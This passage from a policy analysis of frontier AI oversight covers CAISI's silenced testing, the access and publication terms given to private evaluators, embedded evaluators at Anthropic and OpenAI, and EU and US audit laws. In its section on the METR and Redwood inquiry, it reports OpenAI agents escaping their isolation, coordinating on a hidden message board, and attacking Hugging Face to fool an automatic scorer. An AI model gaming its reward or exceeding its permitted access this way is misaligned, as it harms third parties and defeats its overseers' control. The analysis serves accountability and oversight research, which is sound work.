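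AP's report of 8 November described a looser arrangement. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff from reprisals, told AP that the administration had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. This account and the earlier one may describe the same change at different stages, and neither shows that all three officials had moved.

An informal reporting line can be worse for accountability than a formal transfer. When an agency has a published chain of command, Congress knows whom to question about a decision. If the centre formally belongs to the Commerce Department but takes instructions from the White House, each can say the other was responsible.

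CAISI receives $10 million a year. AP puts this at about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the British institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. These ratios imply British budgets of about $80 million and a little under $60 million, both far larger than CAISI's. CAISI's whole budget would pay for about ten leading researchers at the nearly $1 million a year that Haven said they could earn in the private sector.

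The centre has hired good people despite limited funding. Transformer reports that many regard its technical staff as among the best in Washington, and names Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, as its head of AI safety. More than 40 evaluations is also a considerable output for a small team, but the public can't judge from the total how deep each one went.

### The case for secrecy and White House control

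The administration has not explained the publication halt in any detail, and the White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre. The best argument for secrecy is that some results would help attackers. A report might show how to get round a safeguard that the developer has not yet repaired, or reveal which unreleased model is most worth stealing. Companies may also share more sensitive material if they expect it to stay private.

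Moving the centre closer to the White House may also get its testers heard sooner, because they would report directly to the people who decide what to do about a dangerous model. A White House official told The Information that problems in coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need for such a move. Some supporters told AP that it could bring more prominence and perhaps more money to the centre, which has $10 million and no permanent director.

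The argument for secrecy doesn't rule out publishing some information, though. UK AISI withholds its biology findings but publishes scores for hacking, and CAISI did much the same for GLM-5.2 without publishing any working attacks. The centre could name the models it has tested, say how long it had access to each, and report whether the developer fixed the faults. If even a model's name were sensitive before release, the centre could withhold it until afterwards.

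Keeping the framework secret is even harder to defend, because it is a set of procedures. Officials could keep the exact test questions secret and still publish who takes part and what follows from a bad result. The Cato Institute's *Cato’s Londoño* (2026) complains that a voluntary and unpublished framework will not reassure anyone. This seems right, since people who can't read the rules can't tell whether a company has met them.

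Critics of the closer link to the White House fear that officials will alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry, or politicise decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told AP that treating model safety as a national security matter sidelines consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The testing centre's narrow list of "demonstrable risks" supports his point.

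No public evidence shows that the White House has changed or softened a particular finding. But since the halt, outsiders have lacked much of the information they would need to detect such a change. For example, they know that US AISI and OpenAI disagreed about o1's hacking ability only because both published their results.

Industry pressure does not fully explain the centre's silence either. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, asked policymakers to give the centre more money and responsibility, and defended it to administration officials. OpenAI may have acted out of self-interest, since a company might prefer a civilian tester it knows to security agencies that could delay its products. Still, its support suggests that the decision to silence the centre came from inside the government.

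### More access, less accountability

The May agreements improved the access that developers allow the government, but the June order reduced what the government lets the public see. The 2023 independence test doesn't rule this out, since it mainly concerns what the developer gives up.

More access can make publication less likely. If CAISI had only the public version of a model, its report would describe what any customer could discover, and few officials would object to releasing it. If CAISI uses secret questions to test an unreleased version with no safeguards, the findings are more useful to the government and to anyone who steals them. Security officials then have more reason to get involved, and each of them can ask for something to stay secret.

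With fewer results published, external scrutiny informs only some of the people it is meant to inform. Developers still get the findings and can fix their models, and officials in the executive branch can protect government systems. Customers, independent researchers and voters who might want stricter laws get almost nothing, and members of Congress have had to ask why. These groups find it hard to tell whether a model was tested thoroughly or not at all.

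New York's new testing programme may be able to explain its findings openly, but it has less access to models than CAISSI. More than 80 scientists will examine AI systems for the state and provide evidence for public officials, with computing power from a $500 million partnership. According to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, they can study only what companies disclose publicly, so they can't find out what an unreleased model would do without its safeguards. CAISSI can test such models but can't report what it finds. A body that had this access and could also publish its findings would do better than either.

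The testing centre and the company could agree on publication terms before a test begins. The agreement could require a short public summary within a fixed time after release, with an independent reviewer approving any deletions and each deletion needing a reason specific to the finding. Companies might offer less access on these terms, and the government would have to decide how much that mattered.

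### Whether anyone acts on the findings

A secret report would still do some good if it led the government to stop a dangerous release. OpenAI repaired the two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent in 2025, but CAISI appears to have played only a small part in the larger decisions of 2026.

In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI, which is part of that department, seems to have tested the model only days before Anthropic took it offline. Chris Fall was reportedly briefed on the model's capabilities. But Transformer concludes that the evaluations had little influence, and attributes the outcome to a struggle among presidential advisers, business leaders and cabinet members. It says CAISI also had only a marginal role in the decisions to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

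The American government therefore has power over releases, even though its testing is voluntary. But according to Transformer, neither the federal officials who hold that power nor the AI companies have any legal obligation to act on what CAISI finds. A model could be released despite doing badly in CAISI's tests, or face political obstacles even if it did well.

Transformer reports that the developers' own documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. UK AISI may have searched harder or had more people. CAISI might also have reported its findings in confidence, or concentrated on what the models could do and left testing the safeguards to UK AISI.

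Under the White House accord of September, AI companies are to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked in AP's report what role remains for government testing if companies set up or hire their own evaluators. CAISSI could check the auditors' work, since it has seen unreleased models from most of the same companies, but the administration has not said who will monitor the accord.

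## Non-government evaluators: the Hugging Face investigation and evaluators inside the companies

The American testing centre can examine unreleased models but has stopped publishing what it finds. Private evaluators don't answer to the White House, so they might tell the public more, but they depend on developers for access and usually sign contracts that let the developer check what they write. In 2026 OpenAI let outsiders investigate an attack by its own agents, and several companies then promised to let evaluators work inside them. Both cases give some idea of how much private evaluators can achieve on these terms.

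### The usual terms of a private test

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, surveyed developers in 2025 about the tests that outsiders ran before release. Late that year the Future of Life Institute recorded these terms, partly from the developers' answers and partly from their published documents:

| Developer and model | Longest access for any evaluator | Deepest access | Who controlled publication |
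|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 2 to 3 weeks | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | OpenAI had to approve pre-release findings |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 to 5 weeks | Filters switched off | Google's own staff wrote the reports |
| xAI, Grok 4 | More than 5 weeks | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | xAI could review and redact |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not stated | Pre-release snapshot | Anthropic could review and redact |
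| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Not stated | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | Evaluators could publish freely after release |

The institute listed no outside testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Google DeepMind and xAI didn't name their evaluators, so nobody can ask those evaluators whether the companies' answers are right. A few months earlier, xAI had told the institute that it had commissioned no outside tests.

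The "longest access" column makes the developers' record look better than it is, because it covers only the evaluator who had the most time. Testers of o3 had complained of having only days with the model, which is compatible with OpenAI's answer in mid-2025 that at least one evaluator had more than two weeks. Even the longest period in the table is probably far short of the six months that Anderljung and colleagues recommended.

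Evaluators had better access to model versions than they did for GPT-4, when ARC never had the final model. OpenAI gave its outside testers early versions of GPT-5 and the final candidates for release. But no developer reported letting evaluators fine-tune a model or inspect its internals, although the mid-2025 questionnaire listed both as options. OpenAI also said the outside tests of GPT-5 finished after it had deployed the model widely inside the company, which fits METR's warning that its own test came too late.

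Publication was the weakest point. OpenAI's evaluators could write freely about tests they ran on a released model, but anything they learned before release was covered by a non-disclosure agreement, and they needed OpenAI's approval to publish it. OpenAI also had the final say over what its system cards included. Restricting pre-release findings weakens accountability because those are the findings that could change a decision about release.

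A year later these terms had changed little. In June 2026 OpenAI gave METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a "railfree" version and the model's raw chain of thought, which is good access for a private tester. But METR (2026) warned at the start of its account that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve it. Anthropic's terms for Claude Opus 5.5 in September were slightly different. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, but METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

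Evaluators may have less time than they used to. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed to examine GPT-6 Astra in five business days and received four. SecureBio narrowed its test to fit the time available. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, independent evaluations often need at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another testing organisation, told NPR that evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice.

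In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) had ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly for its "diverse engagement with external testing". OpenAI uses many evaluators, and a variety of specialists is valuable. But SecureBio had only four days, which suggests that some evaluators can't go very deep.

### What METR and Redwood found at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack was a different kind of work because the harm had already happened. In early July 2026 OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a benchmark in which AI agents have to break into software through one specified weakness. The benchmark's designers hadn't intended to include impossible tasks, but they estimate that about 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness. Agents given impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

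OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they found a way to leave messages for one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how roughly 1,200 of them came to share a message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task.

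About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. Evaluators book ordinary pre-release tests when a company is about to launch a model, so such a test would have missed most of the problem.

### How two days became six

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, investigate on its premises. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems, joined them. They planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August and again on 15 and 16 August.

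The extra visits mattered because the first set of evidence was incomplete. For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the gaps in their second draft, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. Some transcripts were in both sets, so the total was about 1,300, and the investigators had written their first two drafts from roughly a fifth of them.

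A sample chosen for signs of intrusion can show how the attack worked, but not how many agents declined to join it. With the fuller set, METR could report that of the 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours when the attack began, over 90% soon took part. The investigators had also thought a recurring label in the messages referred to a phase of some project, but on the third visit they learned that it was usually the name of one of the leading agents.

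They checked the new set by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. The estimate is rough because the sample had only 100 messages, but it is much better than relying on the developer's word that the set was complete.

OpenAI was generous in other ways. It let the investigators question nine of its researchers in some depth, switched off the cyber classifiers that had been blocking their analysis, and raised their limit for querying its models from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. It also attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign of redaction.

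The investigation still had large gaps compared with what METR thinks such an inquiry needs. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. The investigators got interviews and nearly complete records at OpenAI. They couldn't run the research model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and closed even to its own researchers. They also couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to know what to request.

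A less obvious weakness of the analysis was its reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far too much for three people to read in six days, so the investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents running on Sol. METR found that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it summarised an agent's use of stolen credentials without making clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive. METR saw no outright lies from Sol but could not rule them out.

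Using another company's model would have reduced this risk, though OpenAI would probably have been reluctant to send its most sensitive records to a competitor. An evaluator could avoid both problems by running its own capable model on the developer's premises.

### What OpenAI could remove, and who paid

OpenAI and the investigators agreed at the outset that the published report could describe the general scope and terms of the work, and that OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. It did so fairly often. The private report contained over 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some information about how it had trained and used the research model.

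That last redaction is the most regrettable, because the inquiry already excluded how training produced this behaviour. Readers can learn in great detail what the agents did, but very little about why OpenAI came to have agents that behaved this way.

The investigators did have a useful protection: they stated at the top of the report that, apart from removals noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI could still delete a fact, but it could not easily hide that it had deleted something important. Such a statement places little burden on a company, and government testers could use one too. The American testing centre would first need the White House's permission to publish its reports.

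METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, which METR estimated was worth about $400,000. It used the credits for the investigation, so they weren't income in the way consulting fees are. According to NPR, though, METR has acknowledged elsewhere that free computing and access to unreleased models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies".

The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. They wrote in a footnote that "these considerations impacted judgment calls" while they were drafting, editing and agreeing redactions. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but stood by their substantive conclusions.

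Evaluators rarely admit this, and the admission makes the report's facts more trustworthy and its tone a little less so. METR wants future incidents investigated, and it can only investigate if a company agrees. An evaluator with a legal right of access would not have this reason to soften its wording. The fear of deterring invitations hasn't come true so far, at least for METR, which was investigating Anthropic's own incidents by October, according to Tom's Guide.

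The inquiry has a mixed record on the four decisions that bear on independence. OpenAI chose the investigators but didn't pay them. The scope was negotiated. Six of the seven questions resembled ones METR had already proposed, and OpenAI added the seventh, which asked whether the benchmark itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The question was fair, and the answer was yes. But OpenAI set the dates the inquiry covered, which excluded unsanctioned message boards that its agents had used since May and a compromise of its own systems that continued after 13 July. The inquiry also didn't cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or whether the company's own investigation and repairs were adequate.

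OpenAI controlled access throughout and could cut the text, but the public still got a detailed and embarrassing account of an unreleased American model about six weeks after the attack. No government tester has published anything comparable about what happened inside a company. METR also disclosed the terms it worked under, whereas the British and American institutes have never published their agreements.

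### The promise of employee-level access

The investigators visited OpenAI to examine one incident. An embedded evaluator stays longer, has access close to an employee's, and can watch how a company trains and uses its models before anything goes wrong.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in such evaluators. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", Reuters reported. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised on 12 September to follow Anthropic, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Days later OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

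The White House then took up a weaker version of the idea. On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page with four safety measures, one of which was to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and doesn't specify how the reviews should work.

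The word "or" gives companies a lot of discretion. An auditor who spends a week reading documents would arguably satisfy the accord without having anything close to employee-level access. The accord also doesn't define independence, which became a problem with the first evaluator Anthropic chose.

### Anthropic chooses a business partner

Anthropic announced in September that its first embedded evaluator would be the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Faculty's staff would attack the models, test the safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. Anthropic said their access would be "comparable to an employee's", so that they could watch training, follow decisions, speak to staff and check that the company was keeping its safety commitments.

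ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reported that details of the arrangement were "still being worked out". Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. The deal isn't exclusive, so Anthropic can add other evaluators and Accenture can work for other developers.

Accenture has the staff and money to do this on a large scale, and few non-profits do. But it earns money by helping other companies adopt Anthropic's products. In December 2025 the two companies formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, and Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture employees would be trained on Claude. If Faculty, which Accenture owns, reported that Claude was unsafe, the report would hurt a product that Accenture sells advice on.

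Accenture may have more to lose than Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, which risked fees from one client. Accenture could lose work with the many businesses it advises if it issued a damaging report on Claude. Faculty could manage this conflict of interest with separate staff, separate pay and a published policy. NPR found that neither company's press release mentioned the conflict.

Anthropic also pays Accenture directly for its work. According to CNBC (2026), Anthropic explained that there was no settled way to fund independent evaluation and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Paying directly is reasonable as a temporary measure, but Anthropic could have started with an evaluator that had no other business with it.

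A group of evaluators had argued for that in a public letter in September. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the methods behind modern AI. According to Reuters, the letter's minimum conditions include independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. Accenture doesn't meet another of the letter's conditions, reported by Tom's Guide, that embedded evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess.

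### The dispute over who edits the reports

Despite the promises of editorial freedom, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications on 5 October, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. One of them said that by 8 October the talks between Anthropic and some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

The companies were worried that embedded evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having employees observe the evaluators at work and banning anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The ban seems fair, since the concern is real and the rule doesn't affect the findings. Observers would do more harm, because an employee with doubts about a model is less likely to mention them with a colleague from management in the room.

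Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve new firms' reports while the relationship developed. This is the opposite of what Amodei had promised. Outsiders also have most reason to worry about new evaluators, because they have no record of publishing unwelcome findings. It isn't clear whether Anthropic counts Faculty as new.

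OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text. It would redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose any major redactions. METR had roughly the same terms in August.

How much this matters depends on what counts as confidential. Reuters saw an existing contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such terms are normal in most industries, but the same information can be both a company secret and evidence of a model's dangers. For example, the redacted information about how OpenAI trained its research model could be useful both to a rival and to anyone trying to prevent another attack.

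An independent referee could settle such disputes by reading the full report and deciding whether each deletion protects a secret, but none of the published terms provides for a referee.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators inside a company learn a great deal from its staff. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The dispute that followed raised doubts about how freely employees could talk to outsiders.

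Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face inquiry. He wrote that OpenAI had told him it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong or putting anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

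Balesni, who also worked on the investigation, said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, and denied it. Wang warned that staff who raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders could be next.

OpenAI, however, said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it had uncovered "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" they had published. It denied that firing them had anything to do with their raising safety concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It also promised to keep working with outside assessors.

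*OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that the Wall Street Journal's sources said the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI told the newspaper that the misconduct went further, but it has not published any evidence. Outsiders therefore can't tell which account is right, or whether the researchers broke a sensible rule or OpenAI used a rule as a pretext to fire them.

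The effect on scrutiny is much the same under either account. Both involve contact with outside evaluators, and employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can't know what is safe to say. In a post that CNBC quoted, Balesni said that former colleagues feared searches of their personal phones for messages to third parties. OpenAI could reduce this fear without discussing the three cases by publishing a list of what staff may tell an embedded evaluator and promising not to punish anyone who keeps to it. Longpre and colleagues proposed safe harbours for outside researchers, and embedded evaluation seems to need one for employees as well.

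### What OpenAI signed in November

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit that studies AI systems, and Goodfire is a company that analyses what happens inside models. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collected the terms from the organisations' announcements:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Length of first stage | What it can publish |
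|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether anyone would notice | Four months, six people | Two reports, subject to redaction |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not stated | Not stated |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
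| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Not stated | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

(Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task.)

The access is deeper than in any private test the Future of Life Institute recorded in 2025. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the assessment, evaluators can see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and the records of monitoring systems, and can talk to the staff responsible. Goodfire will also study model internals, a form of access that Anderljung and colleagues listed in 2023 and that evaluators had rarely received.

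Apollo's publication terms are the most carefully designed. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish something it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a point, Apollo can report the refusal.

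That rule protects OpenAI from gossip and lets readers see where the company has declined to answer. It also weakens one of the main benefits of having evaluators inside the company, because employees often know about undocumented problems. After the dismissals, some employees may be unwilling to mention those problems.

The agreements fall well short of what Altman had promised in September. The evaluators have no access to Slack, where OpenAI's staff discuss their work, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, although Anthropic had named that as a purpose of embedded evaluation. METR's first assessment covers a single training run, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed something broader.

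All three dismissed researchers criticised the agreements for making it easy to hide things from the evaluators. OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord. The agreements probably meet the accord, which requires much less than the September pledge.

Dismissing the agreements for that reason would be unfair. They are pilots with competent evaluators, no law forced OpenAI to sign them, and Transluce and OpenAI plan a second stage of about eight weeks in early 2027 with broader access. A four-month assessment by six people is also a lot of work. It would come to about two person-years if all six worked full time, compared with at most one for the whole GPT-4 red team.

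### More money, but the same need for permission

Private evaluators have more money than they used to. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, CNBC reported, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. The commitments are about seven times what the American testing centre receives in a year, though they may cover several years. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff.

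This limits METR's dependence on the companies. It takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, apart from free computing, so a company can't threaten to cut off its income. The $400,000 of credits at OpenAI was less than 1% of the new commitments. METR could have paid for the computing itself, but it would still have needed OpenAI to lift the speed limits and classifiers.

Money could not have bought the transcripts, however. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". METR can refuse a contract that gives a developer too much control, but then it sees only what the public sees, and the developer can offer the work to a less demanding evaluator. For-profit evaluators have a further problem. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian told CNBC that an auditor has to wonder whether an unfavourable report will drive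 away clients.

An evaluator can become close to a company even without receiving fees from it. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the offer down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an evaluator that might one day sell itself to the company it examines has an unusually strong reason to stay on good terms with it.

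Embedded evaluation has so far increased evaluators' access more than their control over the four independence decisions. The companies chose every evaluator. Anthropic pays Accenture, while METR can use its own funding. OpenAI agreed the scope of each assessment and kept METR's narrower than METR wanted, though METR sets its own priorities within the chosen training run. Both companies can still limit what evaluators see. Apollo has gained the most control over results, because it can tell readers what OpenAI removed or refused to confirm.

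Government testers don't worry about losing a client, and some can draw on secret knowledge that Apollo and METR lack, but officials can restrict their work. In 2026, officials in Washington stopped one government institute from publishing and asked companies to delay another's access.

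## Attempts to make the conditions binding: laws and audit standards

Private evaluators need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and in 2026 UK AISI also needed the US government's. A law can instead require developers to allow testing. Of the six ASPIRE conditions, access, independence and expertise are the best established in legal texts, though often in weak forms. Only the EU has set a figure for testing time, and none of the main texts explicitly directs evaluators to look for unknown faults.

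The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a 2025 code of practice, describes one way for developers of the most advanced models to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). California passed two laws about AI auditors in September. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would create federal duties.

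| | EU Code | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | FRONTIER Act (a bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must accept outside scrutiny | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Nobody | Developers above set levels of revenue and AI spending |
| Who chooses and pays | The developer, which also supplies resources | The developer | Whoever wants an audit | The developer, but the largest must use a licensed verifier |
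| What the outsider may see | The model with few or no safeguards, and related information | "All materials reasonably necessary" | Whatever the contract allows | Records, staff and systems |
| Who gets the findings | The EU's AI Office, through the developer's report; the public gets a summary where needed | The state and the public, with redactions | No set recipient | For the largest developers, the government and the developer at the same time; the public gets a redacted copy |
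| What follows a bad finding | The developer adds protections and reassesses; the regulator can order a recall | A possible fine | Nothing automatic | A written response; in an emergency, possible suspension of the model |

### The EU Code: outside tests before release

The AI Act is binding but the Code is voluntary, so a developer can show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Commission could enforce the rules from 2 August 2026 by requesting information, obtaining access to models or recalling them.

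The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The independent experts who led the drafting of the chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They warned that the threshold could soon cover hundreds of models, which would extend scrutiny to many that are far from the frontier.

Before a signatory puts such a model on the EU market, it must assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other risks. For each risk, it must run its own tests and bring in independent external evaluators.

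The Code's access provisions cover six of the nine kinds of access that Anderljung and colleagues listed. Evaluators should get output scores, model internals, a helpful-only version if there is one, relevant training data and earlier test results, and the Code mentions fine-tuning as a way to draw out a model's abilities. However, the Code qualifies much of this with "as appropriate", so a developer could argue that a particular test doesn't need it.

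The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example, not a strict minimum, of suitable time for testing with most risks and methods. This is five times what SecureBio received for GPT-6 Astra, but less than a sixth of the six months that Anderljung and colleagues wanted.

The Code defines independence fairly strictly. Evaluators must not depend on the developer for money, operations or management, and must reach their conclusions free from its control. A developer also needs the evaluators' express permission to store or analyse their test questions and results. This makes it harder to train a model on the questions before the next test.

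One of the two exceptions lets a developer skip outside evaluation of a risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must not create a materially different way for the harm to happen, score higher on relevant quick benchmarks (apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk), or have any known difference that would make it materially more dangerous. A model that leads the field would usually fail the benchmark condition, so the exception mainly helps smaller models and minor updates.

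But the developer makes the comparison itself, and the reference model need not have had any outside evaluation. A model can qualify if it was on the market before the Code appeared, the developer knows it well, and the developer has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

The other exception applies when a developer can't find qualified evaluators. The developer must start looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. This is a sensible response to a real shortage, but it could also reward a company whose contract terms are so restrictive that good evaluators turn them down.

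If the assessment shows an unacceptable risk, the developer has to add protections and assess the model again. The developer decides what is acceptable, using criteria it wrote. The AI Office can challenge that judgement only if it has staff able to do so. In 2025 the drafting chairs wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and they cited UK AISI, which has no law to enforce, as the example to follow in recruiting them.

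### Illinois: an audit of the company's own rules

Illinois chose a different kind of scrutiny, an annual audit by a third party that the developer hires. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in one incident. The auditor must check whether the developer has met the Act's requirements, including whether it followed its framework. These details come from the version the state Senate passed, and the signed Act may differ in places.

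The auditor examines the company's conduct and doesn't necessarily test a model. The framework must describe the company's approach to using outside assessors, but the text doesn't require the company to let any outsider assess its models. A company could therefore pass its audit without an external evaluator ever attacking its safeguards.

The independence rules cover the most obvious conflicts. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The text doesn't define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether the rule would exclude a business partner, such as Accenture if it audited Anthropic. A company can also replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year.

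Auditors get unredacted versions of the documents that the developer publishes, along with other necessary materials. The developer can forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require auditors to read everything on its premises. The text gives auditors no express right to question staff. It protects safety employees who report serious dangers to state or federal authorities or to certain people inside the company, but not those who report them to the auditor, which looks like a significant gap after the dismissals at OpenAI.

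The company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. It must describe each redaction and give the reason for it. State officials also get the redacted copy, and the same limits apply if they ask to see the report. Another clause makes any unredacted report the state holds confidential, so the drafters evidently expected officials to see some unredacted reports. But the text gives officials no clear right to read what the company removed.

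If the auditor finds that a company broke its own framework, the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation, but the law gives no one the power to delay a release. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of any covered company's annual revenue. Because companies are penalized for breaking their own commitments, they also have a reason to promise less. A company can weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

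### California: approved auditors whom nobody has to hire

According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the state's SB 813 would have created a state commission to write two sets of standards for AI audits, one for minimum legal compliance and one for more advanced safety. Legislators removed the commission and the standards on 24 August 2026. BSA, a trade association for software companies, welcomed the change but still called a separate state system for auditors "premature".

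GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the law that the governor signed on 9 September. The law directs a state agency to develop, by the start of 2028, a way to designate "independent verification organizations", which are auditors that have shown they can assess the risks of an AI system. It explicitly does not require any developer to hire one. The office of Jerry McNerney, the state senator who wrote the law, calls the framework voluntary.

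A designated auditor must be free of operational and management dependence on the company it assesses. Unlike the EU definition, this requirement doesn't cover financial dependence. The auditor can take "reasonable market rates" from the company but must stop financial relationships from affecting its judgement. An auditor with only one large client might struggle to do that. Each year, a designated auditor reports to the agency and the legislature on its methods and funding, but doesn't have to report its findings about any company.

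Companies have one legal reason to take part. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, a court can treat an audit under the state's criteria as relevant but not conclusive evidence. That might persuade a developer to pay for an audit, but probably only one it expects to pass.

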